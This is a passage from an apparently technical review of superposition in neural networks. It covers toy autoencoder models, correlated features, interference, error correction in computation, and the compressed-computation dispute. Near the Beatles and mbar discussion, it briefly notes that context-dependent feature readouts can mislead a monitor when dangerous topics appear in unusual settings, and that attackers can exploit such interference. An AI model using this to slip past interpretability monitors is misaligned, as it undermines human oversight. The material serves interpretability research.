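If κ is above 3, this rate falls as C_i grows. The best solution then gives features shares that make their rates equal. It drops a feature if its rate is lower than the others' even with no share, and gives it a whole dimension if its rate is still higher when it has one. If κ is below 3, the rate rises as C_i grows, and the best solution gives the most important features a whole dimension each and drops the rest.

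Sparsity raises the kurtosis, κ. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly between −a and a, κ is 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. If the active values follow a normal distribution, κ is 3/p, which exceeds 3 whenever p is below 1. A prediction therefore needs the distribution of a feature's active values as well as its frequency.

For six features in three dimensions, five of them with importance 1, the formulas of Scherlis and colleagues give these limits for the sixth, with evenly spread values:

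| p | Kurtosis | Dropped if its importance is below | Own dimension if its importance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 0.05 | 36 | 0.09 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

In this model, the sixth feature gets its own dimension once its importance reaches 2.5, no matter how sparse the features are. By contrast, when Scherlis and colleagues trained the 2022 model with six features in three dimensions, a feature could share a dimension even if it was orders of magnitude more important than any other.

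The 2022 model also has a different geometry, in which many features have a share close to 1/2, as in opposite pairs. In the quadratic model, the share changes smoothly with importance, and all the features that share dimensions form one large group. Small groups such as these pairs would make the neurons easier to interpret, because a suitable rotation leaves each neuron with only a few features.

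### Mixed neurons with room to spare

In both models, features share dimensions because there are too few for each to have its own. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues describe how two features can end up on one neuron even when there are plenty of neurons. Their model resembles the 2022 one but has no constants b, and only one feature is active at a time, always at value 1. The loss also includes an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the latent vector's entries.

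The penalty makes each feature end up on a single neuron. It pushes all of a feature's weights towards zero with the same force, while the feature benefit pushes each weight away from zero in proportion to its size. Usually only the largest weight remains, and which one that is depends largely on the random starting weights. If two features have their largest weight on the same neuron with the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them can't keep its weight there. If the signs are opposite, ReLU removes the interference and both features can keep their weights.

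With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting with the same neuron, so about five pairs collide. About half of those have opposite signs and keep sharing the neuron, which leaves two or three neurons with two features each. Experiments by Lecomte and colleagues matched this kind of estimate. To avoid such neurons by adding width, a network would need roughly as many neurons as the square of the number of features.

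A commenter on the report objected that two features are never active together in the training data, so sharing a neuron does no harm, and predicted far fewer mixed neurons if features could occur together. The authors replied that unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that the effect needed testing. Shi and colleagues note that both noise and a penalty can preserve such chance arrangements. A shared neuron is therefore weak evidence that a network has too few neurons for its features.

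### Which conclusions survive a change of model

The result that linear models never gain from sharing depends on the loss counting errors on inactive features. If it counted only errors on active features, a linear model could store two features in opposite directions and have zero loss when only one is active, because the false reading of the inactive feature would not count.

ReLU is not essential either. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) uses an odd power as the activation function, with features equally likely to be positive or negative. Unlike ReLU, an odd power doesn't set negative interference to zero, but it shrinks small readings of either sign. Cubing turns 0.1 into 0.001 and −0.1 into −0.001, and leaves 1 unchanged.

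The preference for negative overlaps matters less in large models. The squared length of a sum of d unit directions cannot be negative, so their average pairwise overlap is at least −1/(d − 1), which is close to zero when d is large. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a related result for models whose readout has its own weights. In these models, the table of readings for single features has equal entries on its diagonal, and the other entries are small and average zero.

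*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) changes the task to applying ReLU to each input and the loss to the fourth power of the errors, which penalises large errors more heavily. Training produced a code in which each feature uses a small set of neurons and the sets overlap, rather than a collection of polygons.

In both the 2022 model and the quadratic one, training balances the value of a feature against the interference it causes. It drops features of little importance, and sparser features share more. The activation function and the loss determine where the boundaries between these outcomes fall, how very important features are treated, and what shapes the features form. For a real network, this supports the rough prediction that rare and unimportant features are the most likely to be missing, but it does not support a numerical threshold taken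 from a toy model.

### Repeated runs and poor solutions

Training does not always find the best solution, even in these tiny models. Elhage and colleagues found two dimensions much harder to optimise than three, so they fitted each pentagon model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. For a variant with ten features and five neurons, they trained 1,000 models at each sparsity level. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) used 20 random starts for each model size, across 48 combinations of features, dimensions and sparsity.

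Gradient descent may be unable to recover a feature once it has dropped it. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* analyses solutions in which some features form a regular polygon and the others have zero weights and a negative bias. The missing features' values are negative before ReLU, so ReLU outputs zero, and small changes to their weights do not affect the loss. Gradient descent then has no slope to follow, even if representing those features would lower the loss.

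Several signs suggest that training has stopped at a poor solution:

- Runs with the same settings end with different losses or arrangements.
- An arrangement built by hand, such as a regular pentagon, has a lower loss.
- The features' shares add up to clearly less than the number of dimensions.
- The loss is still falling in sudden steps. Elhage and colleagues saw such steps when features jumped from one share to another.

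Keeping only the run with the lowest loss is the right way to find the best solution, but it is less suitable for predicting what a single training run will produce. McGrath found that far fewer starting points can lead to the best solution than to a worse one, so most runs may end at a different solution. A forecast for a network that someone trains only once should use the results of all the runs, including how often each feature was missing.

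## Allowing for features that occur together

Most of the toy models in the previous section treat features as independent, but in real text "December" and "Christmas" often appear together. For two features with a large overlap, the first thing to check is how often both are active on the same input. If each is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, both will be active on about 100 inputs in a million. The true number could be anywhere from zero to 10,000, and it can't be inferred from the Gram matrix. As the dog and forest example showed, this number can determine whether a latent vector more likely came from a pair of features or a single one.

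It also helps to score the readout separately on inputs with both features, only one, or neither, because inputs with neither make up almost all of an average over all inputs.

### Alternating and simultaneous interference

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) divides interference into two kinds, using a distinction from Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. Interference between two overlapping features is alternating when only one of them is active and simultaneous when both are.

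Suppose two on/off features, A and B, have unit directions that overlap by 0.3. The tied reading for A is 1 when only A is active, 0.3 when only B is active, and 1.3 when both are. If the features never occur together, the network only has to tell 1 from 0.3, which it can do with a negative bias and an activation function. If they can occur together, it has to give 1 and 1.3 the same output while still treating 0.3 as inactive. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this is much harder for the functions that transformers use. If the overlap is negative, the reading when both are active falls below 1, and it reaches 0 when the overlap is −1.

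The two kinds of interference also depend differently on sparsity. If A and B are independent and each is active with probability p, alternating interference occurs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is roughly proportional to p for rare features. Simultaneous interference occurs with probability p². The benefit of storing a feature is also proportional to p, so greater sparsity reduces the harm relative to that benefit only for simultaneous interference. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference largely determines whether a model lets features share dimensions.

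When features are correlated, making them rarer no longer makes sharing a dimension more attractive. If A is active with probability p, and B is active on half the inputs that contain A, both are active with probability p/2. This is proportional to p, as are the other terms in the comparison.

Two equally important on/off features in one dimension show the effect. They can have opposite directions, or they can share one, as in McGrath's "confused feature" solution. With a ReLU readout, opposite directions cause errors only when both features are active, and a shared direction only when exactly one is. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the average total squared errors are:

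| How often B is active when A is | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 1% (independent) | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |
| One third | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| Half | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| Always | 0.0200 | 0 |

Storing one feature and reading the other as zero gives a loss of 0.01 in every row. The crossover is at one third for any two rare features of equal frequency.

Mutually exclusive features, in the top row, can share a dimension without interference. Short token sequences are an example because only one two-token sequence can end at a given position in a text. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons in the Pythia language models that respond to 21 compound terms, including "social security". They found many neurons that distinguished a compound from its separate words but also responded to many different unrelated sequences. Summing the activations of three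 such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed.

Features can also be mutually exclusive at the level of whole documents. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. A separate feature for document type would be enough to tell which meaning applies. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) extends the idea to several independent groups of mutually exclusive features. Features within a group can then share dimensions, and each group has its own subspace.

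Graded features that never occur together can also share a dimension without losing information if their directions are opposite, because a ReLU readout then recovers both exactly. But if their directions overlap positively, a weak value of one feature can give the same reading as a strong value of the other.

### Correlated features in the 2022 toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested how correlation affects their model by training it on sets of correlated or anticorrelated features. In a correlated set, a single random draw decides whether all the features are zero or all are active, and each active feature gets an independent value between 0 and 1. Fur, ears and eyes in pictures of animals might form such a set. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

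The trained models had an order of preference for correlated features:

1. They put the features at right angles, so that the features do not interfere.
2. If there was too little room, they put them side by side, with positive overlap.
3. If there was still too little room, they merged them into one direction.

For anticorrelated features the preference was reversed. The models let them interfere, preferably with negative overlap.

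A model with six features in three dimensions showed both tendencies. The features formed two correlated sets of three, for example animal features (fur, ears and eyes) and building features (corners, windows and doors). Training often arranged them as an octahedron, in which each dimension holds one feature from each set, pointing in opposite directions. The three animal features are then at right angles to each other, so a readout with ReLU can recover all of them from a picture of an animal alone. Errors occur only when an animal and a building appear together.

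Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement a local almost-orthogonal basis, and they also saw it in a larger model with two correlated sets. If real networks have the same structure, a researcher who restricts the data to one kind of input could treat the active features as nearly free of interference. It is far from certain that they do, because the evidence comes from bundles whose features are always active together.

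When a model merges two correlated features with values a and b, it keeps their main principal component, (a + b)/√2, and discards the other, (a − b)/√2. Principal components are perpendicular directions in the space of feature values, ordered by how much the data vary along each. The pairs (0.9, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.6) have the same sum, so after merging both give readings of 0.6 and 0.6. These readings still show that the bundle is present and how strong it is on average, but not which feature is stronger.

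For the correlated sets in this experiment, the sum of the two features contains 7/8 of their total mean square and the difference contains 1/8. Storing the sum is therefore a better use of a single dimension than storing one feature, which would keep only half.

Elhage and colleagues studied the transition using three pairs of correlated features represented in two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, their six directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more frequent, the two directions in each pair gradually merged. With the densest data, the solution matched principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the components with the most variance.

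### How interference can support the signal

In the merged solution, interference is useful because each feature's reading depends partly on the other feature. Prieto and colleagues based their 2026 paper on this possibility, and they argue that the usual view of interference as noise that a network must keep small or filter out is incomplete for realistic data.

Four words can be stored in two dimensions and read back linearly without error if "Lennon" and "McCartney" always occur together and so do "barometric" and "mbar". The first pair shares the vector (1/√2, 0), and the second pair shares (0, 1/√2). When "Lennon" and "McCartney" are both active, the tied reading for "Lennon" is 0.5 from the word itself plus 0.5 of interference from "McCartney", which adds up to the correct value of 1.

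The general argument starts from the linear autoencoder, the model without ReLU. Its best solution makes the table P = WᵀW a projection onto the m principal components with the most variance, with the constants b taking care of the averages. If the data vary only along those m components, the projection leaves every input unchanged. The reading for feature i is then exactly f_i, of which the signal supplies P_ii f_i. The interference must supply the rest:

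interference = (1 − P_ii) f_i

If the data are exactly low-rank and the model keeps every component, the interference a feature receives from the others is proportional to its own value and makes up for a direction that is too short. Real data are only approximately low-rank, meaning a few components account for most of the variance. The expected squared error is then the variance in the components the model leaves out. ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of the resulting false readings.

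The projection also needs smaller weights. A model that filters interference needs directions of about length 1, so their squared lengths add up to roughly the number of stored features. In the projection, the squared lengths add up to m. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 with filtering and 1,000 with the projection. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, therefore favours the projection. A tight bottleneck, where m is much smaller than d, also favours it.

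Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features with circular correlations, where each feature, like a month of the year, occurred mostly with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, a ReLU model arranged the features in a circle, as the linear model did. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. Opposite pairs need at least six dimensions to hold all 12 features, so the ReLU model relied on correlations when it had too few dimensions to filter out the interference.

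### Ten thousand words

To get more realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out prepositions and other very common words, and treated each as an on/off feature. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a word has the value 1 if it appears anywhere in them. They trained the 2022 autoencoder with ReLU on about 1.6 million samples and checked it on another 180,000. They call this setting Bag-of-Words Superposition, and it has natural correlations while the true features are still known.

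With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as sports, proper names and verbs. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back, which is consistent with the argument about weights.

In the data, "January" occurs more often with "February" and "December" than with "August", and the two leading principal components of the month words trace a circle. A model with 1,000 dimensions learned directions for the months that also formed a circle. No two of these directions were at right angles, but a linear readout still recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so they meet the definition of linear superposition.

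The vectors for seasonal words pointed towards the vectors for their months. "December" therefore raises the reading for "Christmas", while a passage that lists all 12 months hardly affects it, because the months' contributions nearly cancel.

Most words did not behave like the months. In a model with 800 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5 for R², a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. The remaining words, more than half the vocabulary, met neither definition. Even with this lenient threshold, which accepts a reading that misses half the variance, there are fewer linearly recoverable words than dimensions. The nonlinear readout raises the total to 5.7 words per dimension, so most of the gain from compression in this model depends on filtering.

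Prieto and colleagues found that using longer passages as samples strengthens the shared structure, and that a linear readout can then reproduce more of the model's output. A layer that represents a single sentence might depend less on context than these experiments suggest.

### Reading a word from its usual company

To find out whether interference helps a particular feature, Prieto and colleagues compare its reconstruction alone and in context. The test has three steps:

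1. Activate only that feature, at value 1, and record the reading. No other feature can contribute.
2. Record the reading on real samples that contain the feature. If interference were only noise, it would usually be worse than in step 1.
3. Look at samples with similar context but without the feature, to see whether the context causes false readings.

"Beatles" was almost impossible to reconstruct on its own. In context, "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had R² values above 0.5, and the reading for "Beatles" was better than in isolation in 81% of the validation samples that contained the word. Related words raised its reading, and when they appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and ReLU suppressed most of the false readings.

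A simple example shows how one bias can allow both. Suppose a word's direction has a squared length of 0.8, its bias is −0.6, and its usual context contributes 0.6:

| Word | Usual context | Reading after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| present | absent | 0.2 |
| present | present | 0.8 |
| absent | present | 0 |
| absent | absent | 0 |

The context cancels the bias, so the word's own signal comes through. But an unusually strong context, contributing 0.9, gives a reading of 0.3 even without the word, which is higher than the reading for the word alone.

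In the trained model, the reading for "Christmas" was about 0.2 when the word appeared alone and came closer to 1 when words such as "December" and "Day" appeared with it. The pressure unit "mbar" was an extreme case because the model could not reconstruct it without context such as "barometric". Such context improved the reading for "mbar" in every validation sample that contained it.

A readout can score well in validation even if it partly infers a feature from others that usually occur with it. For someone monitoring a network, this is worst when the cases of interest are unusual, such as a dangerous topic in an innocent setting. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can also deliberately activate features in combinations that natural data never contain. Sparse autoencoders don't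 automatically avoid the problem, since they can learn directions that mix correlated features, as *Feature Hedging* (2025) and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) report.

A network can place a feature near related features and still read it back poorly. Prieto and colleagues found that even words with an R² below 0.3 formed clusters by meaning. The model had placed these words near the ones they usually occur with, but it had not stored enough information to tell reliably whether each one was present.

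### Shared dimensions with a meaning

Features can also share dimensions because their meanings are related. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental from structural interference. Incidental interference affects unrelated features, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", which can share dimensions because they almost never occur together. Structural interference reflects a relation the network can use, such as the order of the days of the week.

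One illustration places five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along an axis perpendicular to that plane. A list of five separate directions would leave out how the features are grouped. Undoing the overlap makes sense when interference is incidental, but when it is structural, this would discard part of what the network represents.

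The shape alone is not enough to tell whether interference is structural. Elhage and colleagues obtained triangles and opposite pairs from independent features with no meaning, and the outcomes of a game are mutually exclusive, which is itself a reason for them to share dimensions. Evidence for structural interference has to come from the data or from how the network uses the shape.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle of months from the fact that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. Yet when they removed every sentence containing two months, the circle persisted at moderate numbers of dimensions. They explain this with a hidden variable that governs the statistics and so also affects many other words. In this case, counting how often two features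 occur together does not fully show how they are related, because two months can be connected through "snow" or "harvest" without ever sharing a sentence.

Some shapes do not come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, with each pair of numbers appearing only once, so the inputs were uncorrelated. Its number representations still contained circles, because the network had stored the sines and cosines of angles that it needed for the calculation. Accuracy was 94% when the researchers kept only the dimensions with these values and 3% when they removed only those dimensions. Circles of this kind do not require superposition. Prieto and colleagues call the features that form them value-coding, because a direction represents a quantity rather than whether a property is present.

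### Noise or help

Stevinson and colleagues consider it still an open question whether networks mostly filter out interference or use it. The toy models at least show what each account requires.

If features are independent, the other active features contain no information about the one being read, so their interference can only be noise. Correlation alone does not make interference useful. With enough dimensions, both the 2022 models and those of Prieto and colleagues kept correlated features at right angles. Interference became useful when there were too few dimensions and a few shared patterns explained much of the data. Weight decay made useful interference more likely.

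The two accounts partly agree. Elhage and colleagues had already found that models with too few dimensions for their features tend to give correlated features positive overlap. In their correlated pairs, however, every principal component had substantial variance, so merging two features made them indistinguishable. Word data have much more shared structure, and many words can contribute to each readout without all of them merging.

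Large language models have correlated features and usually train with weight decay, so both mechanisms are plausible in them. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle of months in a small two-layer transformer, but it was again trained to record which words had appeared. Training a model to predict the next word might produce a different arrangement. Prieto and colleagues do not claim a full mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

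The best guides to reading a feature are how often it occurs and which features occur with it. A rare feature that overlaps with unrelated features should be read most accurately when it occurs alone, and the filtering methods described earlier apply. A frequent feature with strong correlations may be safe to read linearly, as the months were. Rare features with a very typical context, like "Beatles" and "mbar", need the most caution, because their readings can look accurate on ordinary data but fail as soon as the context changes.

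## Keeping errors small when a network computes on shared features

A network reads features to compute new ones. One layer might combine "mentions a dog" and "is in French" into "French text about a dog" and add the result to the latent vector, where the next layer reads it. Since every reading contains some interference, each layer computes on slightly wrong values and passes its own errors to the next layer.

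### How errors grow

In the earlier example, 10,000 features have random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and ten of them are active at value 1. Interference typically causes an error of about 0.1 in each tied reading, or √(k/m) for k active features in m dimensions.

Now let the next layer simply copy the features, writing each of the 10,000 readings along a new random direction. The 9,990 false readings then cause interference too, and together they add ten times as much to the mean squared error as the ten true values do. If v is the mean squared error at one layer, the mean squared error at the next is about

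v + (k + dv)/m

| Layer | Typical error without a threshold | Typical error with a threshold after every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.10 |

Without a threshold, the error is larger than the signal by the third layer. A threshold turns every reading above 0.5 into 1 and every other reading into 0, so the next layer starts from exact values on almost every input.

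The network has to apply the threshold early. If it first does so at the second layer, where the typical error is 0.35, about 7% of the absent features (some 740) exceed 0.5, and the threshold turns them into false features at full strength. The threshold also works only for on/off features, because it discards graded values.

The main difficulty is that the network has to remove errors from more features than it has neurons. A separate threshold for each feature would take 10,000 neurons, but the layer has only 1,000 dimensions.

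### Computing every AND of two features

The AND of two on/off features is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute it as ReLU(f_1 + f_2 − 1). A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so computing the AND of every pair this way would take that many neurons.

If every pair has its own threshold unit, the latent vector that the units read can be quite small. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated how many dimensions it needs when the feature directions are random. A unit adds the tied readings of its two features, which gives about 2 if both are active and 1 if only one is, and compares the sum with a threshold. For a million features with ten active, their formulas give roughly these numbers of dimensions:

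| Requirement | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The average number of wrong outputs is close to zero | 2,600 | 1,500 |
| All outputs are almost certainly right | 2,200 | 1,400 |

The first requirement is stricter because errors come in clusters. Each feature belongs to almost a million pairs, so one unusually bad reading can produce many wrong outputs, and a few inputs with such readings can dominate the average. The best threshold is above 1.5 because about ten million pairs have exactly one active feature, while only 45 have two.

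This still takes 500 billion units. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, reduce the number by letting pairs share neurons:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1 and a bias of −1. The neuron's output is above zero only if at least two of its features are active.
2. To read "dog and French", average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both features.

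Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each feature is connected to 5% of them, so a typical pair shares 25. If "dog" and "French" are active along with two other features, each shared neuron outputs at least 1, and the average is about 1.1. If "French" is absent, a shared neuron outputs zero unless it is also connected to one of the other two active features, and the average falls to about 0.1. Some pairs share far fewer than 25 neurons by chance, so guaranteeing a small error for every pair requires a larger layer.

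Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active features and readings accurate to within ε, on the order of log⁸(d)/ε² neurons are enough, where d is the total number of features. This bound grows very slowly with d, but it is still large. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸(d) is already about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1 and the unknown constant set to 1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as one neuron per pair of features. The theorem therefore describes how the number of neurons needed grows with d, but it provides little information about networks of realistic size.

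It also assumes that the layer receives each feature separately. If the input features share dimensions, the layer has to read them first, and the reading errors enter every neuron. The paper's abstract gives a figure of about d^(2/3) neurons for this case. The theorem for a single layer gives only about √d neurons, and the exponent 2/3 appears in the theorem for deep networks, where errors have to stay small enough to correct. These figures omit powers of log d.

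### Correcting errors between layers

Hänni and colleagues require every reading of a feature to be within ε of 0 or 1, because a threshold that separates active from inactive isn't enough for further computation. In their example, the input is two numbers between −1 and 1, and each feature is active if its number is positive. A threshold at zero reads both features perfectly. But inputs on opposite sides of zero can be arbitrarily close together, and a layer of ReLU neurons changes its output only gradually, so no such layer makes the AND of the two features linearly separable.

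Their deep network imitates a Boolean circuit, which is a sequence of layers of simple logical operations on one or two features. It alternates layers that compute with layers that correct errors, so it is twice as deep as the circuit. A correction layer works as follows:

1. Each feature gets a random set of about √(m/k) neurons, with a random sign, +1 or −1, for each.
2. The layer reads every feature and adds the reading, times the sign, to each of the feature's neurons.
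3. It rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. A sum of eight ReLUs can do this correctly if the total is off by less than 1/3.
4. Later readouts average over a feature's neurons, taking the signs into account.

Suppose a neuron is connected to 400 features, one of them active with sign +1, and each reading is off by about 0.005. The errors have random signs and add up to about 0.1, so the neuron receives roughly 1.1 and rounds it to 1. The layer rounds the neurons' inputs rather than the individual features, so m neurons can remove the errors from more than m features.

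The limit on that number follows from step 3. For a fixed k, each feature uses about √m neurons, so each neuron receives readings from about d/√m features. If every reading is off by about 1/√m, the total error in a neuron is

(1/√m) × √(d/√m) = √(d/m^1.5)

To keep this below 1/3, d can be at most on the order of m^1.5, where m is the width of the network and d is the width of the circuit it imitates. Imitating a circuit of width d therefore takes about d^(2/3) neurons per layer, and the full formula multiplies that number by k².

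Correction keeps errors from growing, which Hänni and colleagues say they could otherwise do exponentially in the number of layers. Interference remains after correction because the features still share neurons, so the new readings are again off by about √(k/m).

Each layer of the circuit, including the input, can have at most k active features, and k must stay below about m^(1/3). If three or more active features share a neuron, its true total can exceed 2, and rounding cuts it off. The limit on k rules out many circuits. For example, a circuit that computed all pairwise ANDs at every layer would go from 10 active features to 45 and then to 990. The result allows failures on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument for deep circuits is a proof sketch, with supporting material still in draft.

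### Why computing costs more than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a lower limit on the number of bits in a network's weights by counting the different functions the network might have to compute. Suppose a network has to rearrange d features, so that each old feature determines one new feature. There are d! possible rearrangements, and each needs different weights because the same weights always give the same outputs. The weights must therefore contain at least log₂(d!) bits, which is roughly d log₂ d. The same argument applies to a list of d′ chosen ANDs and gives on the order of d′ log d′ bits.

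A layer that connects m neurons to m neurons has m² weights. With a fixed number of layers and of bits per weight, a network needs at least on the order of √(d′ log d′) neurons to compute d′ features, so m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features. The order of this limit stays the same even if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction (less than half) of inputs.

The number of dimensions needed for storage grows far more slowly. A threshold can read on/off features when at most two are active and overlaps are at most 0.2. By the earlier guarantee for random directions, 6 ln(2d)/0.2² dimensions are enough to keep overlaps that small.

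| Features | Dimensions sufficient to store them | Neurons necessary to rearrange them, with one matrix of 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| One million | 2,200 | 1,500 |
| One trillion | 4,200 | 2.2 million |

The values in the two columns are not directly comparable, since one column gives a sufficient number and the other a necessary one, but their growth rates are. Squaring the number of features doubles the value in the first column and multiplies the value in the second by more than a thousand. Storing features takes little space because random directions work for any task, whereas weights that compute with features have to encode which ones go together.

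The limit doesn't apply to computing all pairwise ANDs, because that is a single fixed task and the weights don't have to encode which task to perform. When the next layer uses particular ANDs, its weights must encode which ones.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit, using on the order of √d′ log d′ neurons. These networks make no errors, so any number of them can run in sequence. Each AND gets its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. Each active input feature adds 1 to the channel, and a bias of −1 leaves a signal only if both features are active. Later steps average over the channel and remove the remaining noise. A feature that takes part in very many ANDs would activate too many channels, so these features need separate methods.

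The drawback is a much stronger assumption about sparsity, since the main construction allows only two active features. With k active features, the number of neurons grows by a factor on the order of k × 2^k × log d, and k × 2^k is already 10,240 for k = 10. The network of Hänni and colleagues is wider for very sparse inputs, but its width grows only with k².

### What trained networks do

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that trained networks use them. Experiments on small networks provide some evidence about what training produces. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later found output channels in two-layer networks trained on sparse ANDs. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks with a narrow hidden layer on all pairwise ANDs and described the resulting circuits as dense, unlike the sparse theoretical constructions.

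Evidence from language models is weaker. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 small has plateaus, regions where small changes to a latent vector hardly affect the output. Error correction would produce plateaus, but Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus only weak evidence of it.

Successful probes are not good evidence either. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable. A probe may therefore find "dog and French" in a network that never uses the combination. They suggest that this may explain why Marks could read arbitrary XORs (whether exactly one of two features is active) from language models.

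### The compressed-computation dispute

In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a small network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. It received 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1 and had to output the ReLU of each, using 50 ReLU neurons. A network that used each neuron for only one feature could compute 50 outputs perfectly and output zero for the rest. Each zero output has a mean squared error of 1/6 when its feature is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083, and the trained network's error was lower than that.

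Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network first placed the features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Because the directions overlapped slightly, the connection delivered each feature mixed with traces of the others. The neurons could lower the loss by undoing this mixing, without computing any more ReLUs. The task was equivalent to producing

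ReLU(f) + Mf

where the matrix M contains the mixing.

The advantage disappeared without the mixing from M. When a network trained with mixing was then trained further without it, its loss immediately returned to that of the simple solution. The advantage grew with more mixing, up to a point. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the trained network, and Shi and colleagues note that these were single runs without error bars. Still, removing the suspected cause tests it directly, and the original result no longer counts as evidence for computation in superposition.

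*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* removed the residual connection and changed the loss. The network still learned only half the features with squared error, but learned all 100 about equally well with the fourth power of the error. An error of 0.5 adds as much loss as 25 errors of 0.1 under the square, but as much as 625 under the fourth power, so the large errors from ignoring features raise the loss far more. The best solution without sharing had about 26 times the trained network's loss. Exponents from 2.5 to 8 gave similar results.

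Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved the activity caused by one feature to another feature's neurons, the second feature's output became the strongest in every pair they tested. Sharing neurons still made the outputs less accurate. Outputs for active features reached only about 81% of their correct value, because smaller outputs also leak less into the outputs of absent features.

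Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers, so the dispute is partly researchers correcting their own work. The current view is that training can produce computation in superposition in a small network, depending on the loss function. The trained code resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, but it handles graded values in a single layer and has no correction step. Whether deeper networks learn to correct their errors is still unknown.

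## Testing a trained model for interference

A test for interference in a trained model must start with candidate feature directions, because the true ones are unknown. They are easiest to find in the output layer, which has one direction for each class or token and computes that direction's inner product with the latent vector. Stevinson and colleagues point out that these directions often outnumber the dimensions. The image classifier ResNet-18 has 1,000 classes and 512 latent dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B has more than 128,000 tokens and 4,096 latent dimensions. In earlier layers, the candidates usually come from a sparse autoencoder.

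Four kinds of measurement are possible:

| Measurement | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overlaps between output directions | Which classes or tokens could disturb each other's readings | Whether they do so on real inputs |
| Connections between candidate features in different layers | Which connections may be side effects of overlap | Whether the candidates are the features the model uses |
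| Loss at different widths | Whether the loss falls as fast as the squared overlaps | Whether overlap is the reason |
| Errors caused by small, deliberate changes to the input | Whether the errors follow the pattern of the overlaps | Whether they would disappear without overlap |

### Interference weights

Suppose one layer writes features into shared dimensions and a later layer reads them out. Multiplying the matrices along the path between the layers gives a virtual weight for every pair of features, which measures how much the first feature changes the reading of the second. Some virtual weights are useful to the network, while others exist only because feature directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the second kind interference weights. Their note is informal, and they express low confidence in all its claims.

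They demonstrate the effect with the 2022 toy model, which they treat as a circuit that copies each feature from input to output. Its virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. Copying uses only the diagonal entries, so the pentagon's off-diagonal entries, 0.309 and −0.809, are all interference weights.

Outside such a simple task, it is less obvious which weights to count. Olah and colleagues consider two definitions:

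- Compare each weight with the ideal weight, the one a network with room for every feature would have. The difference is interference.
- Set a single weight to zero and measure the loss. If the loss does not rise, the weight is interference.

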